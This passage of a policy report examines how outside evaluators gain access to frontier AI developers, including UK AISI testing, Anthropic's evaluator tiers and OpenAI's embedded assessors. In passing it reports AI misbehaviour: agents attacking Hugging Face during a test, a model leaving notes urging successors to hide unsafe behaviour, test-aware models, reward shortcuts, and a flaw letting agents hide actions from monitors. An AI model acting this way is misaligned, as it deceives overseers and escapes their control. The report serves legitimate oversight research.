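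A request from Washington is therefore the most likely explanation for the missing Mythos 5.1, though this is unconfirmed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to models that the two companies launched on September 22, three weeks later. UK AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. If the policy was already in force, it may have delayed British testing of some models without preventing it.

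On October 11 the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he didn't name the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

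When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan was confident about the current models. But he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The interruption seems to have come from an apparent objection by the US government rather than a loss of trust between the institute and Anthropic. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, still described its relationships with developers as trusted. The institute and Anthropic had worked together for at least a year, and Anthropic had publicly praised the results.

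Being part of a government probably helped UK AISI recover its access. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph, and a nonprofit has no minister to lobby for it. But UK AISI had apparently lost access because it belonged to a foreign government. On September 9, the day of Semafor's report, Anthropic promised METR, an American organization, wide-ranging access.

Legal powers are an alternative to voluntary cooperation. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). UK AISI has no such powers, unlike the European Commission. Such powers would have been of limited use in September, because a rule that a company must submit a model before selling it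 in Britain has little force when the company offers that model only to American organisations. If the US government had forbidden the transfer outright, a British order would have forced the company to disobey one of the two governments.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An evaluator can also take part in joint testing but have little control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines three exercises in which government institutes tested models together. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot, the second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The network had ten institutes, and the United States missed the third exercise, so there were 29 records, each covering one institute in one exercise.

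Each record is coded for two kinds of authority, based on the published reports. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the models, computing power and other resources the test needs. In these exercises, the coding of infrastructure authority depends mainly on whether an institute ran the models itself.

In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual part of the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for the people labelling the answers, and led the analysis. The institutes had discussed the categories of harm together, and Singapore turned them into practical testing materials.

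Kenya's institute labelled the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. It took a larger role in the third exercise, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, creating new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other institute outside the leadership contributed new tasks. According to the reports, however, a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring used the leaders' methods. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's is not recorded as having run a model.

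Automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring system. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from their records whether this division of authority caused the errors.

National wealth alone does not explain which countries ran models. Canada translated and labelled material and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises. The reports don't reveal whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models. The pilot's report names only the countries that led the pilot, so the evidence about the others comes from the two later exercises.

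The study concerns institutes working with each other, but the same distinction applies to their work with developers. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's filters, it had considerable authority over the attacks, while Anthropic controlled the models. In their companion analysis of African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as controlling its infrastructure only if a provider can't withdraw that infrastructure at will. UK AISI is a leader among the institutes, but by that standard it had no more control over Mythos 5.1 than Kenya had over the models in the joint exercises.

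Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in joint testing get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and have freedom over its analysis and clear rights to publish. In the tests of Anthropic's filters, the institutes had direct access and led the attacks. Publication is harder to judge, because the government may prefer to say nothing even if a developer allows publication. UK AISI has published critical findings, including an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5. But when a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given UK AISI their latest models before release, the government replied that it did not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

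## Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Outsiders can't verify such a slowdown by testing a finished product, so his first step was for each company to embed a team of evaluators with access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

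Amodei's two main worries concerned events inside AI companies. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. An evaluator who only receives a model shortly before launch could miss both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

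He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic later explained that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners on the premises to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admitted that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may report, while a bank does neither with its examiners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for AI legislation, which could bring the arrangement closer to the banking model.

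### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

On September 18 Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

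On the same day, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR published an open letter on how embedding should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets conditions that include the following:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings.
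- The evaluator should have full editorial control.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

Accenture does not appear to meet the condition on other business, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025.

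The announcement and the letter came out on the same day, so neither was a reply to the other. Anthropic did address payment, acknowledging that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly. This was candid but answers only part of the objection, because Accenture would still have a business partnership to protect even if a pooled fund paid for the evaluation.

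Anthropic presented Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because the firm helps businesses and governments in many industries use AI. This is reasonable, since someone who has installed AI systems in a hospital may think of failures that a laboratory test would miss. But Accenture could have that experience without being Anthropic's business partner.

Anthropic later wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The forum's condition is stricter. Accenture is large enough to do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it, so it might meet Anthropic's conditions but not the forum's.

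Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members are tied to the industry through donors and staff who move between organisations. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he found that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard for independence, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

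These are real gaps, and a job offer during an evaluation could influence someone, but they don't make Accenture's position any better. Friendships at Anthropic and a sales partnership are both conflicts to disclose, but only the partnership gives the evaluator's organisation a direct commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

### The negotiations over publication

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

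The companies worried that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Another would have prevented evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction would protect secrets, but evaluators who work with several companies can notice when one has weaker safeguards than the rest.

Some information is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Competitors would want to know how the design worked, but evaluators would also need to know about it, because they could learn less about the model's intentions from its written reasoning.

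Companies already had considerable power under their contracts with evaluators. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are common in technology companies' contracts, but they matter more for an embedded evaluator, since much of what it learns inside the company will be confidential.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

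The claims about October 5 come from unnamed sources, but Anthropic's answer confirms that it wanted approval rights in some cases. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Employees may be less frank with a manager in the room, and METR managed only one private interview before publishing its 2025 review of Anthropic. Prompt publication matters because a developer that can delay a critical report until after a launch has less need to block it.

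### The tiers

Anthropic announced its new system the next day. It wrote that it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see much of this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Reuters described three tiers, which Anthropic was still developing.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
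|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of work | Narrow investigations | No specific scope reported | The company's risks, incidents and practices |
| Information | Limited | More than in tier 1 | Close to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see |
| Anthropic's approval to publish | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Redactions | No separate rule reported | Anthropic can require them | Anthropic can require them in narrowly defined categories |
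| Right to dispute redactions in public | None reported | Yes | Yes, without revealing the redacted information |
| Evaluators named | SecureBio | None | METR |

Publication rights change most from tier 1 to tier 2, where the evaluator no longer needs approval to publish. Tiers 2 and 3 have similar publication rights and differ mainly in access.

Accenture's tier is less clear. In September Anthropic called Accenture an embedded evaluator, which it defined as one with access comparable to an employee's. But in October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. METR was therefore the only evaluator in tier 3, although Anthropic had announced Accenture first. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

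### METR's team inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could matter as much as access to files, since new colleagues often need someone to tell them which documents exist.

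Three kinds of information remain off limits:

- customer data;
- material protected by legal privilege, such as advice from the company's lawyers;
- the architecture of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic restricts access to architectural details because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, when the stakes justify sharing these details, Anthropic generally tries to do so after internal approval. This exception is useful, but Anthropic decides when it applies, and METR may not know enough about a design to realise it should ask.

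METR has also accepted restrictions on its own staff. The embedded team works under binding confidentiality agreements, and METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. These restrictions protect Anthropic's secrets without stopping METR as a whole from working with other developers. However, the METR staff who know Anthropic's earlier risk reports best may not be able to compare them with the embedded team's findings.

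Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers would then know that the two disagreed but would have trouble judging who was right.

These terms give METR more freedom than it had in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that evaluation, though METR approved the final text.

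They also match some of what METR had asked for. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR said its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations. The article doesn't mention a guarantee of private interviews or a deadline for publication.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and relies on donations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic provides the office space, the hardware and free tokens. These are much weaker incentives than a fee, but METR would lose them if the relationship ended.

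A permanent on-site team of evaluators has more time than visiting investigators to notice that data is missing and to keep asking for it. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits, Reuters reported, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

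It is too early to say how much the embedded team will find. METR did not attribute either of its autumn reviews of Anthropic's August risk report to the embedded team. The first appeared on October 20, five days after the announcement, so it would be a poor test of the new access even if the team had contributed.

### SecureBio and the way up

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

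That is the only way Anthropic has described for a named evaluator to move to a higher tier, and it is not a firm promise. METR's history suggests how this might work in practice. In the year before Anthropic gave it tier 3 access, METR published several reviews of the company's risk reports and placed a researcher there for three weeks.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control what they published, but SecureBio still needs approval to publish even though it has completed a pilot review. Perhaps Anthropic considers one pilot too little to establish a relationship. SecureBio also has a policy of not letting developers remove unfavourable findings, but Anthropic could respect that policy and still withhold approval for the whole report.

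Publicity would make an outright veto awkward, as it did with METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, but would do less to prevent a delay or a request to soften the wording.

The current review may also be too narrow. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised Anthropic's assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks for relying largely on subjective evidence. It noted that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public information behind its conclusions. The post recommended giving an assessor all the data Anthropic had used, along with answers to follow-up questions, as SecureBio had described in its report on an earlier Anthropic risk report. It also called for such an assessment with every major model release, because a review of a periodic risk report may come too late to inform people about a new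 model.

### Can six people cover a company?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". By comparison, large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's team has to read internal reviews, training records, incident reports and test results, and design its own evaluations. Krell expects the reading to take up most of the team's capacity and some things to go unreviewed.

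Others in the same article were more positive, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both men work for security firms, so they know what auditing a large organisation involves, but neither had inside knowledge of METR's work at Anthropic.

Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but how much this matters depends on the problem. Suppose the team can read one in twenty of the company's incident reports, chosen at random. If 40 reports show the same flaw, the team has about an 87% chance of reading at least one of them, but if only one report shows it, the chance is 5%. A small team can therefore find a widespread flaw fairly easily, but will probably miss a single serious event unless someone tells them about it.

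The team can follow leads rather than choose at random, and worried employees can talk to it in person. METR's earlier three-week placement at Anthropic showed that even one capable person can find new weaknesses, but it did not show how many that person missed.

The size of the team hardly matters if it reports a problem, because readers can look at the evidence, but it matters much more if the team reports finding nothing. METR's promise to describe its limitations is therefore important, especially if it includes what the team had no time to examine.

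Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it increases the number of embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. Adding people with different expertise would probably help more than just adding more people. The forum's letter recommends embedding several organisations, partly so that each can cover the risks it understands best.

### The tiers as a scale

The three relationships differ on every question that the general scale of collaboration raises.

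| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture's Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes | Internal information, tools, hardware and office space | Material on one chapter of a risk report | Still being worked out in September; testing planned |
| Who leads | METR leads its own assessments | SecureBio reviews a chapter that Anthropic wrote | Not settled |
| Who may publish | METR, subject to redactions | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | More limited rights than METR's |
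| Earlier relationship | Reviews since 2025 and a three-week placement | A pilot review | A commercial partnership |
| Level of collaboration | Resource exchange | Information sharing | Resource exchange, if the testing goes ahead as planned |

METR's arrangement stops short of joint testing because nothing Anthropic has announced involves the two sides planning tests together. This is probably good, since METR's team can learn from Anthropic's staff every day and still reach its own conclusions.

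Anthropic's tiers specify who may publish, which most of the earlier scales leave out. If a report came from tier 1, for example, readers know that Anthropic approved it. But the tiers are less precise about access to the models. Charnock and colleagues specify at which level an evaluator can fine-tune a model or look at its activations, while Anthropic's term "employee-like" could cover many combinations of permissions.

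The link between access and publication is harder to justify. An evaluator in tier 1 sees the fewest secrets but has the least freedom to publish. If Anthropic only wanted to protect confidential information, it could use redactions, as it does in the other tiers. An approval right also lets it stop a report because it thinks the report is wrong or unfair. Anthropic may reasonably worry that a newcomer will misunderstand its models, but it could correct factual errors and publish a response, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

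Anthropic also defines the tiers and decides who enters them and who moves up, which is betterment in Himmelman's terms. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

METR and Redwood have described this pressure. They said their report on the Hugging Face attack left out nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what OpenAI redacted. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted and edited the report.

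Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's standard can't address the hope of future access. Anthropic's tiers make that hope more concrete, because SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's work while Anthropic considers whether to promote SecureBio. The forum's letter rules out any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings. Anthropic hasn't said that promotion would depend on SecureBio's findings, but it could make it easier to believe that promotion won't by publishing the criteria before SecureBio finishes its review, or by letting someone else decide.

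## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

On November 16, 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its tiers, OpenAI named four outside assessors that would work inside the company. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were established evaluators. The fourth, Goodfire, does interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the arrangement a pilot. Two earlier OpenAI accounts of how outside testing should work help show what changed.

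### OpenAI's guidance on outside testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work:

- **Independent evaluations.** Outside teams use their own methods to study a risk, such as whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gives them early versions of the model, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with access to its raw written reasoning.
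- **Methodology reviews.** Outsiders assess OpenAI's own tests, as METR did for gpt-oss. OpenAI prefers this when few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat an experiment.
- **Expert probing.** Specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel tried out biological scenarios on versions that would answer any request. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

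OpenAI sorted these three by purpose and did not rank them. On the four-level scale of collaboration, a methodology review counts as information sharing and the other two count as resource exchange. But expert probing probably gives outsiders the least independence of the three, because they supply ratings for an assessment that OpenAI writes.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It also says it reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts.

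The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this account go further. One requires written approval before any publication and does not limit the grounds for refusing it. It also makes a model's output confidential if OpenAI has not released the model by the planned publication date. If an evaluator's findings led OpenAI to keep a model internal, the evaluator would need permission to tell anyone why. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator might not have been free to describe these restrictions.

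OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that a report state which kind of claim it tests: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards hold. The report should also describe the "harness" (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) and the computing budget. In one UK AISI cybersecurity test, a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A score from a smaller budget would have been only a lower bound on the model's ability.

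Evaluators should also check whether a model achieved its score by exploiting shortcuts. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded successes achieved this way.

This advice is sensible, but it is mostly about how evaluators should report, not how a developer should treat them. It also leaves out misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to a footnote, OpenAI was not trying to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment.

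One of the document's examples shows why this is difficult. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might prevent its release, to see whether it would do badly on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison runs. Its good behaviour may therefore have been a response to the test. An evaluator can avoid this problem by examining what models did during training and everyday internal use, but it needs the developer's records to do so.

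### Four assessors, four sets of terms

The November agreements mostly concern misalignment, and they give outsiders some of those records. The terms vary a lot:

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do a model's internals reveal during training? |
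| Team and time | Six people for four months | Not reported | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Embedded researchers; time not reported |
| What passes | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
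| Who leads | Apollo, on four agreed claims | METR, within that run | Transluce, on material that OpenAI selects | Not reported; the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Who may publish | Apollo, subject to redactions and a rule on staff conversations | Not reported | Transluce, subject to redactions and only on released models | Goodfire plans to publish some findings |
| Earlier relationship | Joint research on scheming | Evaluations since 2023 and a three-week placement | None mentioned in its announcement | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
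| Level of collaboration | Resource exchange | Resource exchange | Resource exchange | Closest to joint testing |

**METR** will study a single run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. According to OpenAI's description, which thezvi quotes, METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI chose its largest run to date. This is better than letting the company pick any run, since it could pick a well-behaved one, but METR will still learn little about the others.

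OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. One reason to repeat that work is that during the summer exercise, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA.

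**Transluce** published the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks, but no payment.

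If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

The public learns less, because Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because outsiders can test a released model to some extent, but have no other way of learning about an internal one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, the committee would know and could act, but the public could not tell whether it had acted.

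**Goodfire** will use its software to monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Goodfire's collaboration may be the closest of the four on the four-level scale, since its researchers will help OpenAI's staff do their jobs better. It is also the least like an outside check. Goodfire's work might well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not count as a fourth independent opinion.

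### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, that of its successors or the controls on them. There is some evidence that this can happen. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

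Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect this.

For the first claim, Apollo can compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If later copies attempt subversion more often than earlier ones, and the training in between rewarded similar behaviour, training is a likely cause. In related joint research, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour whatever they think the grader wants over the user's instructions.

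Apollo can disprove the third claim with one clear example from OpenAI's records. Proving it is harder, because the records might not show every attempt. The strength of the evidence for the third claim therefore depends on the fourth. If OpenAI cannot reliably detect reasoning about subversion, finding no attempts is weak evidence that there were none.

Apollo will receive relevant code and data, along with results from reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints. This access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

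Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

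Suppose Apollo concludes that one training method rewarded models for hiding mistakes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the transcripts and the details of the method, leaving a clear conclusion with little visible support. Readers would know that something was missing and why it mattered, but they would have to rely on Apollo's reputation in place of the missing evidence.

Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. This right is an improvement on the 2025 excerpt that made the contract's terms confidential, and is more than METR and Redwood had in the summer exercise.

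### What the attestation rule does to an unwelcome finding

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI confirms it in an official statement, called a formal attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

To see how this could work, suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that part of the monitoring was off for a weekend while employees were using a new model. One of three things could happen:

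- OpenAI confirms it, and Apollo publishes the fact.
- OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs. It can publish the finding, although OpenAI might ask it to redact the logs themselves.
- OpenAI declines, and the logs for that weekend fall outside the agreed period. Apollo can write that OpenAI declined an attestation and that it is therefore less sure about the third claim. It cannot write that the monitoring was off.

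The rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer might have misremembered or be repeating a rumour about another team. A formal request also gives the company a reason to check, and a false official statement would be much harder to excuse than a careless remark. METR similarly got better information from Anthropic in 2025 by using a written checklist.

But OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, the matter is confidential or the truth is embarrassing. In the last case of the example, readers would have trouble telling which reason applied. Apollo can resolve the question after a refusal only if it has enough access to find the evidence itself, and OpenAI decides how much access Apollo gets. Apollo depends more on attestations when that access is narrower.

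The request could also expose the engineer. If Apollo may speak to only two people who work on monitoring, OpenAI could easily guess who mentioned the weekend. OpenAI might never try to find out, but an employee deciding whether to speak would have to consider the risk.

Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, since one refusal in 20 requests would look very different from 15 in 20.

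### How far the pilot meets Altman's pledge

On September 12 Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The terms announced in November are much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought only two of the four were really allowed to talk to employees. According to OpenAI's descriptions, Apollo and Transluce can talk to its researchers, so they may be the two she meant. Apollo can suggest people to speak to, but OpenAI chooses them.

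Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams, and that it gave each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral, but the assessors' own descriptions largely support both points. Transluce says, though, that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which any company would want to do before giving outsiders access to its offices.

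The assessors' scope leaves a more important gap. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, and thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessors has that task. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that allegation, but an evaluator with a broader task could look into claims like it.

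OpenAI emphasises how much access it gives outside assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can use model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the people responsible for the work. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier model assurance work, said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

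Both sides have a point, because access can be deep by the standards of earlier outside testing and still fall well short of an employee's. The clearest evidence on the pledge comes from Transluce, which had no obvious reason to play down an agreement it had just negotiated. It wrote that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. METR's team at Anthropic has access much closer to an employee's.

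OpenAI and Transluce intend to run another assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. They plan to include more models and information on how test results affect release decisions, but have not finalised the details. OpenAI also said that the pilot supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and this looks like a retreat to the weaker of the two promises. The newsletter still welcomed the pilot as a first step, because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and nobody had forced it to run the pilot.

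### The October dismissals

In October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with the assessors, it fired three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators.

OpenAI disputed this. It said that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

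Both accounts may be true. An employee fired for giving an evaluator more than the rules allowed would have both mishandled company information and lost their job over contact with an evaluator. Neither side's public statements settle whether the dismissals were fair. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules said and whether OpenAI enforced them equally in other cases.

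All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi, and all three later called the November terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were still negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but his description fits the terms OpenAI announced a few weeks later.

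Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI may see it differently. But an employee who is unsure what is allowed can easily stay safe by telling evaluators only what the job requires.

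### Why informal contact still matters

An evaluator with formal access can request only the records it knows exist. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Suppose Apollo is allowed to examine one training run, and an engineer mentions over lunch that OpenAI stopped a different run early because the model behaved strangely. Apollo can then ask for that run, which it might not otherwise have heard about during its four months.

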